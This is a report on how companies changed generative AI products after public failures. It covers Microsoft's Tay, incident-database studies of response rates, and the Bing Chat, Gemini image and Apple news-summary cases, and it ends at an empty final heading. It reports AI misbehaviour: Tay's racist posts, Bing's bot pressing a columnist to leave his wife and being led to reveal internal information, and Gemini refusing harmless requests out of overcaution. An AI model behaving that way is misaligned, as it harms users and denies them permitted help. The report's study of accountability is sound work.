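# What Public Exposure of Generative AI Failures Has Changed in Deployed Products

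## How a public failure is recorded and what counts as a change

Some generative AI products, such as chatbots, image generators and search summaries, fail in public. For example, a chatbot insults people or gives dangerous advice, or a search feature presents a joke as fact. Companies' responses have ranged from issuing an apology to removing the product permanently, and outsiders often struggle to tell what, if anything, has changed.

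An early and simple case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Vanian (2016), in *Microsoft Unveils Sarcastic Millennial Chat Bot Powered By Artificial Intelligence*, reported the launch that afternoon. Tay was supposed to get better at conversation through practice. Within hours it was posting racist and sexist messages, including a denial of the Holocaust. Ingram (2016), in *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, pointed to a design that repeated users' statements, apparently without any filter for racial slurs. Hernandez (2016), in *Microsoft Silences Its Tay AI Chatbot After Racist Rants*, reported that Tay also made offensive remarks that were not repetitions. Microsoft deleted many of the tweets, and just after midnight on 24 March the bot signed off with a message about humans needing sleep.

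Microsoft first told reporters that some of Tay's responses were inappropriate and that it was "making some adjustments", then that it had taken the bot offline because of a "coordinated effort by some users" to abuse it. It published an apology on its blog on 25 March. Five days later, Tay came back online. Fortune (2016) reported that it was no longer racist, although it tweeted about smoking drugs in front of the police. It also got stuck repeating "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second, swamping the feeds of more than 200,000 followers. Microsoft shut the bot down again, saying it had put it online inadvertently during testing, and never relaunched it.

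Most later cases are harder to follow than Tay. Microsoft was both Tay's developer, the organisation that built the system, and its deployer, the organisation that offered it to users. The bot also misbehaved on a public feed, where anyone could take a screenshot.

### Six possible outcomes

An incident is an event in which an AI system reportedly caused or nearly caused harm. Its exposure is the first wide publication of the failure, whether by the press, users, researchers, campaigners or a court filing. One or more of six outcomes can follow an exposure.

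*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) has a similar list of five kinds of action a developer can take when a released model turns out to be dangerous: block particular users, limit how often people use the model, reduce its capabilities or features, prohibit certain uses, or shut it down. The table shows the six outcomes alongside these five "deployment corrections".

| Outcome | What happens | Nearest deployment correction |
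|---|---|---|
| Statement | The company comments, apologises or issues a denial, and the product stays as it was | None |
| Patch | The company changes the model, its instructions or its filters, and the feature stays available | Capability or feature restrictions, such as output filtering |
| Restriction | The company limits who may use the feature, how much, where or for what | User-based restrictions, access frequency limits, use case restrictions |
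| Withdrawal | The company removes the feature or product, temporarily or permanently | Shutdown |
| Policy change | A company adopts a new rule, or a government a new law, as distinct from a change to one product | None, though a usage policy against high-stakes applications comes close |
| No visible change | Outsiders find no difference in the product | None |

The lists differ because they have different purposes. O'Brien and colleagues wrote theirs as a toolkit for developers facing catastrophic risks, so it has no category for a company that apologises and leaves the product alone. This report's list needs that category because it records what companies actually do. Their capability category also covers two rows of the table. A new output filter is a patch, while forcing a conversation to restart after a set number of messages is a restriction, because it limits how much people can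 use the feature. Shutdown, in their list, applies to a whole model, but a company can withdraw one feature and keep the same model running in its other products.

The toolkit also depends on the developer still controlling access to the model. O'Brien and colleagues exclude models that anyone can download, because the developer has little power to enforce limits on downloaded copies.

Microsoft responded to Tay's failure with public statements and withdrew the bot. Deleting Tay's tweets doesn't count as a patch because it didn't change the bot itself. O'Brien and colleagues cite Tay and Galactica, a language model that Meta took down after three days because it made things up, as evidence that shutdown is not an uncommon response to a malfunction. But they note that neither system had been up long enough for much else to depend on it, and they worry that companies will be less willing to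 withdraw models that are built into many other applications. If so, Tay's quick withdrawal is a poor guide to what happens when the failing product is a large business.

### Response time

Response time is the number of days from exposure to the first change in the product. A statement doesn't count as a change. Tay's response time was less than a day, from 23 March, when Twitter users began noticing and sharing the offensive messages, to just after midnight, when the bot went silent. O'Brien and colleagues give a figure of 16 hours for Tay, but they count from launch, which slightly overstates the delay. If a product had been on sale for a year before anyone published its failure, counting from launch would add that year to its response time.

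The starting date for response time has to come from the earliest public report or filing, because the date in an incident database may be that of the harm itself. The AI Incident Database's entry for Tay, *Incident 6*, is dated 24 March, a day after the launch. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to use the date of the harmful event where they can find it and the publication date only as a last resort. This suits a record of harms but not a measure of response time, because a harm can happen months before anyone outside hears of it.

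The end point of response time is also ambiguous. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that the European Commission's template for reporting serious incidents asks for an "end date" without defining it. It could mean the day the company fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. Response time, as defined here, avoids this ambiguity because it ends at the first change, however small. However, this means a company can have a very short response time even if its patch does nothing.

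### Where the cases come from

Three public collections supply most of the material for counting incidents, and all of them depend heavily on news.

The first compilers of the AI Incident Database searched Google for key words, read promising links from the top three pages of results and left out hypothetical or purely academic cases, according to the history on the database's site. Now people submit public sources through a web form and editors review them. Atherton and McGregor give editors five tests: a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, harm or a credible near miss, and adequate evidence. For causation, the editor asks whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. Entries that pass are still allegations with public documentation, and the editors do not rule on every factual claim.

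Under these rules, a wrong chatbot answer that nobody relied on usually counts as a product error or an "issue" and gets no incident number. A company could therefore withdraw a feature because of an embarrassing screenshot without the database recording an incident. Records of what happens afterwards are also patchy. Editors attach later articles, lawsuits and company replies to the original incident, but notes on later developments are optional, so an entry that doesn't mention a fix is weak evidence that there wasn't one.

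The AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository also accepts submissions from the public. Sidhu and colleagues report that its definition covers events that become public and cause "or potentially" cause harm, which includes more cases than a test of actual harm would. *Why We Need to Know More*, a comparison of incident documentation practices, lists separate fields for beginning and ending dates in the AI Incident Database but only a year in AIAAIC, which is not precise enough to calculate a response time in days.

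The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the third collection, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, and has automated most of the work. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the steps:

- Event Registry, a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day, groups articles about the same happening and tags the groups that concern AI.
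- A small language model discards groups that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents (actual harm), hazards (potential harm) and unrelated events.
- The models classify the individual articles as well, and the most common label among them can overrule the label for the group.
- Another model writes the title, summary and details from three articles, then checks whether the event matches one already in the monitor.

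The monitor's main weakness for tracking how companies responded is timing. It adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become a separate event. The monitor also generates the summary when it first records the event. If a chatbot fails and the company patches it two weeks later, the monitor will probably show a failure with no patch, or two unrelated events.

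Reliance on English-language news skews the record further. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found that the AI Incident Database draws almost exclusively on English-language media, and that news coverage favours surprising or controversial events. The OECD's older method, in use until November 2024, also relied heavily on English-language news, and its *Event Registry data* refers to more than 150,000 English articles a day. The newer method ranks outlets within each country when it picks articles to summarise, which may help with geographical balance, though the OECD still expects to see only a subset of what happens. A failure reported only in Hindi or Arabic is unlikely to enter the record, as is a fix that only the local press covered. The skew probably also makes companies look more responsive than they are, since an American company is likely to care most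 about the English-language coverage that gets a case into a database.

The number of articles attached to an incident doesn't measure how much publicity it got. Richards and colleagues found that a single prolific submitter often supplies many of an incident's reports. One submitter told them of stopping when new articles added nothing or time ran out. The OECD's numbers are closer to a measure of attention, and its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* uses them that way, tracking coverage of 14 themes over time. But a decline in coverage could reflect either better products or less interest from editors.

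### Asking the companies

The AI Incident Database has tried to get companies to report on themselves. *Introducing AI Incident Responses* (Schwartz, 2022) announced a form for this in December 2022. The form was modelled on the security industry, where organisations have established ways of reporting attacks on themselves so that others can learn from them. Companies that took part would get public credit on the site.

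The AI Incident Database's *Defining an "AI Incident Response"* defined a response as a public, official account from an organisation allegedly responsible for the system. The account would typically cover what happened, why, and what the organisation was doing to repair the damage and prevent a repeat. The database's own model examples fell short of this. In one, the security robot maker Knightscope reported on a 2016 collision between one of its robots and a 16-month-old boy in a Californian shopping centre. The report described the robot's sensors at length but gave few details about preventing another collision.

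Richards and colleagues found that 97% of the reports labelled "response" did not meet the label's definition, and only five were official responses. Editors had applied the label to reactions to an incident from parents, legislators and others, and to quotes that journalists had obtained from spokespeople, who often blamed a supplier or the user. Microsoft's blog post about Tay was one of the five. Richards and colleagues judged that even in the official responses, companies promised to learn without saying what they had learnt or would do differently.

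The database's October 2026 guide redefines a response as a concrete action that someone takes because of an incident, which includes investigating, correcting, compensating, regulating and suing. The new definition is better for tracking changes to products because an apology alone no longer qualifies. It is also much broader, since a lawsuit now counts even if the product stays the same. In the Tay case, the blog post met the old definition, while the shutdown most clearly fits the new one. Counts of responses from before and after the change are therefore not directly comparable.

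### Three problems of inference

Better records would still miss silent fixes. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can rewrite the chatbot's instructions or tighten its filters overnight without telling anyone. Outsiders learned that Microsoft was testing Tay in late March 2016 only because the bot went public by accident. Companies also find many faults before the public does. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of incidents and automated monitoring caught the rest. "No visible change" therefore means only that nobody outside the company has found a change, not that the company made none. Conversely, one harmless answer doesn't show that anyone patched anything, because chatbots can answer the same question differently each time.

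The fixes that companies announce may not work. Microsoft never specified its "adjustments" to Tay, and a few hours of drug jokes and looping messages did not test them. O'Brien and colleagues describe a scenario in which a company tests its model after a repair, possibly with outsiders certifying the result, before it restores service. Without a check like that, the best evidence is a re-test, in which outsiders later try to reproduce a failure that the company has reported as fixed. One clean re-test is not enough, because a later update can bring the fault back.

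The hardest problem is determining why a product changed. After bad publicity, a company may change a product in response to the publicity, because it had already scheduled the change, or because a lawsuit or regulator all but forced it to. Dates can rule out some explanations, since a change made before the exposure can't be a reaction to it, but they rarely settle which of the remaining ones is right. Richards and colleagues compare similar incidents that did and didn't draw a response, which gives some idea of what influences whether companies respond but can't reveal what a company was planning in private.

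It is unclear what led Microsoft to withdraw Tay. Richards and colleagues found no regulation that applied to the bot, and at least some of the press coverage came too late to have caused the withdrawal. Ingram's article appeared on the morning of 24 March, hours after Tay had gone quiet. Microsoft may have been responding to complaints from Twitter users, or its own staff may have been reading the feed.

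## How often a change follows: the database counts

Companies comment publicly on about half of the AI incidents in the databases and restrict or withdraw something after roughly one in seven. These rough figures cover AI of every kind, including driver assistance and facial recognition as well as chatbots. Four studies have counted what happens after incidents. Their cases overlap, but their headline rates range from 1% to 51%, mostly because the researchers counted different things.

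### Statements and product changes

*What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct count. It covers all 1,060 complete entries submitted to the AIAAIC Repository before December 2024 and sorts what followed each incident into ten kinds of action, with some incidents having several. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo did most of the coding. It processed each incident's summary and linked news articles, listed who had done what, and then marked whether each kind of action had occurred. The table gives the six kinds most relevant to what companies do.

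| Action | Incidents | Share of 1,060 | Incidents in which an AI company took the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public statement by the responsible party | 541 | 51.0% | 489 |
| Removal of content or product recall | 121 | 11.4% | 97 |
| Change to design or development | 112 | 10.6% | 109 |
| New law or policy | 79 | 7.5% | 29 |
| Compensation | 65 | 6.1% | 53 |
| Discontinuation of a product or feature | 47 | 4.4% | 39 |

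The remaining four kinds were investigations (34% of incidents), lawsuits (17%), punishments such as fines (11%) and public outcry (9%).

AI companies made statements in 489 incidents and changed a design in 109, a ratio of about 4.5 to 1. The statements counted include denials and justifications as well as apologies. One example is Moodbeam, a start-up that responded to criticism of emotional surveillance at work by defending its product as a way to support remote staff.

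These categories only partly match the six outcomes used in this report. A design change is close to a patch. Discontinuation means permanent or long-term retirement, with Tay as one example. Removal includes both Tesla's recall of about 50,000 vehicles and the deletion of Australian children's photos from training data, which left the AI products in place. Restrictions have no category of their own. When Synthesia, an AI video company, responded to a defamatory incident by limiting content creation to verified business customers, Xiao and colleagues classified the response under new laws and policies.

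One incident can appear in several rows, so adding the rows together would overstate how often products change. Xiao and colleagues report that 28% of incidents involved at least one of four actions: a design change, a removal or recall, a discontinuation, or a new law or policy. The share with a change to a product or its content would be lowest, at about 20%, if every incident with a new law or policy had no other change. It would be highest, at 26%, if no incident appeared in more than one of the three product rows. Elsewhere in the paper they give 22% for what looks like much the same group of actions, which would lower the bottom of the range to about 15%.

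### The 671 incidents with a tangible outcome

The same paper also reports a much higher number: 671 incidents, or 63%, had outcomes that went beyond words. Three researchers identified these incidents before GPT-4 Turbo coded anything, by reading all the incident summaries and following links to news articles where needed. From this number alone, most public failures would seem to lead to a real change.

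The gap is largely due to definitions. The researchers counted refunds, redesigned products, staffing changes and new policies, no matter who was responsible for them. They also counted investigations, but only if they had consequences, and they excluded isolated public statements. A government inquiry could therefore qualify even if the product didn't change.

The coded results allow a rough check on this explanation. GPT-4 Turbo found punishment or compensation in 15% of incidents and one of the four changes described above in 28%. Even if no incident had both, these would cover only 43%, or about 456 incidents, so at least 200 of the 671 must have qualified in some other way. Many probably did so through investigations, which GPT-4 Turbo found in 357 incidents, or lawsuits, which it found in 176. In others, the researchers may have noticed a change that the model missed. Xiao and colleagues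 print only one prompt in full, the one for public outcry, and it limited the model to what the text explicitly stated.

The hand screening also had a different purpose, which was to give the team a varied set of responses for building its list of actions. Including a doubtful case did little harm to that work, for which the team drew 200 of the 671 incidents at random. The 63% is therefore best read as the share of incidents in which somebody did something concrete, and the 20–26% as a rough estimate of how often a product or its content changed.

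### Restrictions and withdrawals in 9,705 records

*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) covers a much larger set of records, with 1,200 from the AI Incident Database, 1,478 from AIAAIC and 7,027 from the OECD's monitor. Each record was represented by one news article, from which GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, extracted every action described as a response to the incident. In a second pass, the model gave each record up to five labels from a list of 32.

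The model found no response in 2,803 records, and a formatting fault lost nine more, which left 6,893. Between 19.5% and 25.2% of these, depending on the database, had a label for "corrective and restrictive actions". That category includes disabling a feature, taking a service offline, pausing it in one country and limiting what people can use it for. It roughly matches restriction and withdrawal combined, while patches mostly fall under other categories.

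The percentages leave out every record in which the model found no response. For the question of how often a failure leads to a restriction, many of those records should be in the denominator, because a company that did nothing is part of the answer. The calculation over all imported records goes as follows:

- If the lowest share applied to all three databases, 19.5% of 6,893 would be about 1,344 records with a restriction or withdrawal.
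- If the highest share applied to all three, 25.2% of 6,893 would be about 1,737.
- Dividing these by 9,705 gives 13.8% and 17.9%.

Dividing by all records instead of only the classified ones lowers the rate from roughly 20–25% to 14–18% for the same incidents. The size of the drop depends on the database, because GPT-5-mini found no response in 5% of the AI Incident Database records, 18% of the AIAAIC records and 35% of the OECD records. If 22% of the classified records in each database had a restriction, the rates over all records would be about 21%, 18% and 14%.

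However, the larger denominator is also flawed, because it includes records that provide no evidence of how companies behave. The researchers told the model to return "No mitigation taken" if an article did not describe an AI incident, and articles that had disappeared or failed to load ended up in the same group. The best denominator is somewhere between 6,893 and 9,705, so the best rate is between 14% and 25%.

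The lower end of this range agrees fairly well with the AIAAIC coding. Xiao and colleagues found a removal or recall in 121 incidents and a discontinuation in 47. Depending on how many incidents had both, 11–16% had at least one. Some of the agreement may be coincidence, since their figure includes content takedowns and leaves out most restrictions on use. Still, the two teams used different models and mostly different cases, and their rates were similar once the denominators were alike.

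### What companies put on record themselves

Formal accounts from the companies are far rarer. Richards and colleagues downloaded the AI Incident Database on 10 March 2025, when it held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. Editors had tagged 163 of the reports as responses, covering 48 incidents, or 5%. Five of these responses were official, so companies had officially responded to at most about 0.5% of the incidents.

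The paper gives the total as 64 in one place and 163 elsewhere. The finding that 97% of tagged reports did not meet the definition must be based on 163, since five official responses out of 64 would make it 92%.

The 5% is a poor measure of company behaviour. In 29% of the 48 incidents nobody knew who had developed or deployed the system, so there was no known company to respond. The tagged reports were also unevenly spread, with 28 on one incident and only one on each of 25 others. The fact that editors began tagging only in 2023 explains little of the low rate, because Richards and colleagues put the share among incidents added since then at 5.8%.

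In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) looked for responses in companies' regular filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), where misleading statements can bring legal liability. Registered companies must use these filings to describe their material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important. The researchers merged records from the same three databases into 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. Of these, 2,230 involved a company that files with the SEC, and 1,901 had suitable filings from both before and after the incident.

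In half of the 1,901 incidents, the company disclosed that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next filing. In another 845 it had disclosed the risk type beforehand and still did so afterwards. The text on the risk rarely changed much:

- In 378 of the 845 incidents, the company left the passage as it was.
- In 368, it altered the wording without adding anything about that type of risk.
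- In 66, it added information about the risk type but didn't refer to the incident's technology, product or harm.
- In 23, it made a revision specific to the incident. Tesla, for example, named its Full Self-Driving feature in a July 2022 filing after a fatal crash.
- In the remaining ten, it reported the incident itself.

Companies themselves reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%, including 23 whose risk type the company had not previously disclosed. The incident-specific revisions add about 1%, bringing the total to less than 3%. Allmendinger and colleagues cite Chincholikar and Chawla's earlier study of filings, which found incident-specific disclosure for a similarly small share, 1.3%.

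If a company's filing doesn't mention a failure, that is weak evidence that the product stayed the same. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has little reason to tell investors about one misleading image in its search results, because the effect on its revenue would be tiny. Companies also make changes for reasons unrelated to disclosure. Allmendinger and colleagues mention that Snap added safeguards to My AI, its chatbot, and that Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless cars after an accident in October 2023. They attribute such changes to pressure from regulators, courts or the press.

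The sample is also a poor guide to chatbots because it leaves out private companies. OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet, but none of its own filings are in the data. Five companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft) account for 76% of the matched incidents.

### Why the rates differ

| Study | Denominator | What the researchers counted | Rate |
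|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | 1,060 AIAAIC incidents | Statement by the responsible party | 51% |
| Xiao and colleagues, recalculated | 1,060 AIAAIC incidents | Removal, recall or discontinuation | 11–16% |
| Popchanovska and colleagues | 6,893 records with a classified response | Restriction or withdrawal | 19.5–25.2% |
| Popchanovska and colleagues, recalculated | All 9,705 records | Restriction or withdrawal | 14–18% |
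| Richards and colleagues | 962 AI Incident Database incidents | Any report tagged as a response | 5% |
| Richards and colleagues, recalculated | 962 AI Incident Database incidents | Official company response | At most 0.5% |
| Allmendinger and colleagues | 1,901 incidents matched to SEC filings | Revision specific to the incident | 1% |
| Allmendinger and colleagues | 1,901 incidents matched to SEC filings | Company reported the incident itself | 1.7% |

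Much of the spread comes from differences in the denominators and in what the researchers counted. A company can withdraw a feature without publishing an official account or amending a filing, so the withdrawal would count toward the 14–18% but not the 0.5% or the 1%. Differences in the source material and the coding account for some of the rest.

Popchanovska and colleagues used the first article linked to each record. If that article came out soon after the exposure, the company may have had time to do little more than comment, and the article would not include any later patch or withdrawal. The choice of article can also change the outcome recorded for the same episode. For example, the technology site CNET published AI-written articles that contained errors. The article in the AI Incident Database record reports that CNET's parent company had paused AI-generated articles. The article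 in the OECD record reports that CNET told staff in January that it would stop using AI to generate articles, but by February was preparing to use the tool again.

Using one article stops a heavily covered incident from counting many times within a database, but the researchers did not remove duplicates across the three databases. The Air Canada case, in which an airline's chatbot misinformed a customer about refunds, appears once in each, so it contributes three records. Allmendinger and colleagues merged such duplicates, which is one reason they have fewer incidents despite using later versions of the same databases.

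**Announced and verified action.** Xiao and colleagues use Air Canada's promise to update its chatbot after the failure as an example of a statement. Popchanovska and colleagues label promises the same way as completed actions, because journalists often describe the two in similar language. One record has a restriction label because OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would respond differently to questions about personal problems and remind users to take breaks. Under this report's definitions, that would be a patch at most, and only once OpenAI had made the change.

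None of the four studies tested whether a product had changed. Their rates measure reported action, so promises that companies never kept raise the rates and unannounced fixes lower them. The studies also give no response times or systematic measure of whether changes lasted. Popchanovska and colleagues leave recurrence and recovery time to future work, and Xiao and colleagues warn that a discontinued feature may return in a modified form.

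Three of the four studies used language models for most of the reading. Xiao and colleagues checked GPT-4 Turbo against human coders on 20 incidents for each kind of action, ten positive and ten negative. It was right 87% of the time overall, but only 80% (16 of 20) for design changes.

GPT-4 Turbo found a design change in 112 of the 1,060 incidents. If it missed a change in one in ten of the other 948, there would be about 95 more, nearly doubling the count. Any changes it reported wrongly would lower the count. Twenty cases are too few to show which kind of mistake is more common, so the true rate could be well above or below 10.6%.

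Popchanovska and colleagues had a second AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, compare 375 extracted statements with the original articles. It judged 86.7% faithful. Most of the others had dropped a hedge or the name of the person or group making the claim, which can make an allegation or a tentative plan read as fact. All 26 "No mitigation taken" results in the sample were correct.

Assigning the labels was harder. Two people labelled 300 records independently and chose exactly the same labels for only 81. They shared 66% of all the distinct labels that either person chose. GPT-5-mini's labels matched each person's more closely, at 76% and 81%, so the difficulty lies at least partly in the categories. The model and the two annotators had only the category names, without the definitions.

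Some individual records are mislabeled. A record about ChatGPT falsely describing a Norwegian man as a murderer has a restriction label, but the restriction in the article was Apple's suspension of its own news summaries in the UK. CNET's pause has no restriction label in either record. Mistakes in opposite directions may partly cancel out over thousands of records, but nobody has shown that they do. The counts are good enough to establish that statements are much more common than product changes, but not good enough to distinguish a withdrawal rate of 10% from one of 15%.

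### No separate rate for generative products

None of the four studies gives a response rate for generative AI alone. Much of their data has little to do with chatbots or image generators. Richards and colleagues, for instance, counted 41 incidents involving Tesla crashes.

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a dataset of generative AI failures. Li and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC by hand and kept 499 incidents in which a generative system was at fault. They recorded the type of output, who was harmed and how, and what had gone wrong, but not what the company did next. Popchanovska and colleagues also collected 50 articles about failures of language models and other generative tools, but used them to test whether their categories worked on new material and published no response rates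 for them.

The rate for generative products could be higher or lower than the rate for AI in general. A company can patch a chatbot on its own servers more easily than it can repair hardware in the field, which should make changes more common. But Li and colleagues found that problems with how people used the system, including malicious use, caused most of the incidents they studied. In such cases, the user may face consequences while the product stays the same. Popchanovska and colleagues examined five records about lawyers who had filed AI-invented legal citations, and none had a restriction label. The courts sanctioned the lawyers, in one case with a $5,000 fine.

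Some generative incidents also have no identifiable product. Neither the developer nor the deployer was known in 9.4% of the incidents that Richards and colleagues studied, and 80% of those unattributed incidents involved deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio). These cases lower any overall response rate even though no particular company has failed to act. A useful rate for generative AI would have to count them separately from failures of a named chatbot or search feature.

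Much of the material for such a count already exists. Li and colleagues include their coded list of generative incidents with their paper, and Popchanovska and colleagues have published their dataset. Both drew on the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. Matching the two lists would give a first estimate, though it would depend on one article per record and on what companies said they had done.

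## Features restricted or withdrawn within weeks: Bing Chat, Gemini images, Apple news summaries and Meta's Muse Image

The database studies don't measure how quickly companies responded or whether the changes lasted, so evidence on both has to come from individual cases. Microsoft, Google, Apple and Meta each limited or removed a generative feature within about five weeks of a well-publicised failure. Because all four companies acted, these cases can't show how often companies act, but they do show what a fast response involves. Three of the four features later returned in some form.

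### Bing Chat

In February 2023 Microsoft opened a preview of a new version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot that ran on an OpenAI model. At first users could talk to it for as long as they liked, according to gHacks' *Microsoft increases Bing Chat turns to 200/20 per day*. Within about a week, people were posting conversations in which the bot argued with them, insulted them or claimed to have feelings. On 16 February the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose published an account of a two-hour conversation in which the bot told him that it loved him and that he should leave his wife.

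The next day, Microsoft limited conversations with the chatbot to five turns and each user to 50 turns a day, according to the company's *The new Bing & Edge*. A turn was one question and one reply. After the fifth turn, Bing prompted the user to start a new topic and cleared the old conversation.

Microsoft imposed the cap one day after Roose's account in the Times, but that account wasn't the first report. OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023) links the cap to a run of incidents in which researchers and journalists got the bot to become "emotional", reveal internal information or get confused. Earlier that week, before Roose's account appeared, Microsoft had also warned that conversations of 15 or more questions could go wrong. The response took several days if counted from the first widely shared posts. The Times may have hastened the cap, but Microsoft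 was probably already considering some kind of limit.

Length mattered because the model has no separate memory of the conversation. With each new message, the software gives the model Microsoft's instructions and the conversation so far, including the user's messages, the model's own replies and any search results, and the model generates a likely continuation. As the conversation grows, the instructions make up a smaller share of that text. gHacks reports that the model sometimes failed to distinguish its own answers from search results or the user's questions. Earlier replies also affect the tone of later ones, so after ten increasingly angry messages from the bot, another angry message is a likely continuation.

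A cap deals with this by discarding the text before much builds up. It doesn't change the model, so a user could still get a rude or false reply within five turns, but not after two hours of provocation in a single conversation.

Microsoft argued that few people would notice the five-turn limit. According to its data, the "vast majority" of users found their answers within five turns, and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. The 1% figure understates the limit's effect because it excludes conversations longer than five turns but shorter than 50 messages, which the limit also cut short.

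Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* describes a social media backlash against the cap and quotes Microsoft's announcement that it intended to bring back longer chats. The first increase came the following week. Neowin's *Bing Chat now has 120 daily turns* and *Bing Chat now has eight turns for each session* report the next few increases, some of which Microsoft made without a press release or blog post. The last increase in the table comes from Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*.

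| Date | Turns per conversation | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February 2023 | 5 | 50 |
| The following week | 6 | 60 |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 |
| Early March | 8 | 100 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |
| Later in 2023 | 15 | 150 |
| Later in 2023 | 20 | 200 |
| Later in 2023 | 30 | 300 |

The final limits are six times the original ones. A 30-turn conversation is twice as long as the 15 questions at which Microsoft first reported the problem, so by then the cap alone could not have been preventing it.

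Microsoft was making other changes at the same time. It added a choice of tone, from "Precise" to "Creative", and described a counter that showed users how close they were to the limit. gHacks also mentions background changes. When Microsoft raised the limit to ten turns, its executive Yusuf Mehdi credited engineers with "steady progress" on quality in a post that Digital Trends (2023) reproduced, but he gave no measurements. Microsoft may have raised the limit because the model had improved, because users disliked the limit, or both.

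### Gemini's images of people

Google added an image generator to Gemini, its chatbot, at the start of February 2024. About three weeks later, users began sharing historically inaccurate pictures, such as Black and Asian soldiers in German uniforms from the Second World War. Others complained that Gemini refused to draw white people at all. Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* reports that the pictures went viral and that Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people the same week. Android Central's *Google explains what went wrong with Gemini's AI image generation* dates the stop to 22 February, so Google took a few days at most to respond.

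A day later, Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, published an explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), that described two separate errors.

The first was in how Google had tuned the feature, meaning how it had adjusted its behaviour after building it. Google wanted a request for, say, football players to produce people of more than one ethnicity, since its users live all over the world. That makes sense when the request leaves ethnicity open, but the tuning did not make an exception for requests where the context determines it, as it does for most pictures of a particular army in a particular year.

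The model also became too cautious over time and refused harmless requests because it treated them as sensitive, an error separate from the tuning error that produced the images of soldiers. Raghavan wrote that someone who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get exactly that. He didn't specify how Google had done the tuning, so outsiders couldn't judge from the post how hard the tuning would be to undo.

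The pause covered all pictures of people, even those with no historical setting, such as a present-day family at a picnic. Gemini could still draw landscapes, animals and objects. Google blocked the whole category because it could do so immediately, whereas training the system to recognise when diversity was out of place would take longer. Raghavan promised "extensive testing" before the feature returned but set no date.

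In a note to staff that Michigan Public (2024) reported, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the responses "completely unacceptable". He also promised updated product guidelines, a better launch process, and more evaluation and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a product fail. These would count as policy changes if Google carried them out, but they were internal, and nobody outside the company could easily check them.

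On 28 August 2024, just over six months after the pause, Google announced that Gemini would again generate people, now using a newer image model called Imagen 3. Subscribers to the paid versions got the feature first, in English. Gemini still would not make photorealistic pictures of identifiable individuals, depictions of children, or very violent or sexual scenes. Google took about 60 times as long to restore the feature as it had taken to pause it.

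### Apple's news summaries

Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features on recent iPhones, can condense a group of notifications into one short message. In December 2024 the BBC complained that one of these summaries, shown beside the BBC's logo, contained a made-up headline. Silicon UK's *Apple Suspends AI-Generated News Notifications After Errors* reports that the summary falsely said Luigi Mangione, the suspect in the killing of a health insurance chief executive, had shot himself.

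The complaint was public by 14 December, when Willison (2024), a software developer, wrote about it. Willison also described an earlier mistake, in which the feature had turned a New York Times headline about an arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, into "Netanyahu arrested". Losing a single word can reverse a headline's meaning. As Willison understood it, the summaries came from Apple's own model, which has about three billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine a model's output) and is small enough to run on the phone.

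ChannelNews' *Apple's Controversial AI-Powered News Summaries Suspended* describes one of the later mistakes, in which Apple's summary of a BBC Sport story said that "Brazilian tennis player, Rafael Nadal" had come out as gay. Nadal is Spanish, and the story was about someone else. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders called on Apple to remove the feature.

Apple's first public reply, in early January 2025, offered much less than that. iDownloadBlog's *Apple has temporarily disabled notification summaries for news and entertainment* quotes Apple as saying that Apple Intelligence was still in beta, or public testing, and that an update "in the coming weeks" would make it clearer when a message was a summary. A clearer label might stop readers from blaming the BBC for Apple's mistake, but it would not make the summaries accurate.

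On 16 January Apple went further and switched off summaries for news and entertainment apps. Apple called the change temporary in a statement published by Silicon Republic (2025). Summaries for messages and most other apps stayed on. MacRumors' *iOS 18.3 Temporarily Removes Notification Summaries for News* (2025) also describes a new warning in the settings about errors, and italic text to mark the remaining summaries.

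Apple's response was the slowest of the four, though its exact length depends on what counts as a change. The suspension reached testers of the next iPhone software version at least 33 days after the complaint became public. Everyone else waited another 11 days, until the general release on 27 January, and their phones could keep producing false headlines in the meantime.

Two things probably contributed to Apple's delay. Microsoft and Google ran their chatbots on their own servers and could change them for all users at once, while Apple delivered its change through a software update. Apple had also started with a smaller remedy, the label, and suspended the summaries only after the complaints continued.

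Apple restored news summaries in iOS 26, released in September 2025, eight months after suspending them. Users could now choose whether to have news summarised, and Apple warned them that a summary could change the meaning of a headline. This made permanent the label that critics had rejected as inadequate in January. Apple may also have improved the model, but the warning is not evidence of that, and readers still have to catch any remaining mistakes.

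### Meta's Muse Image

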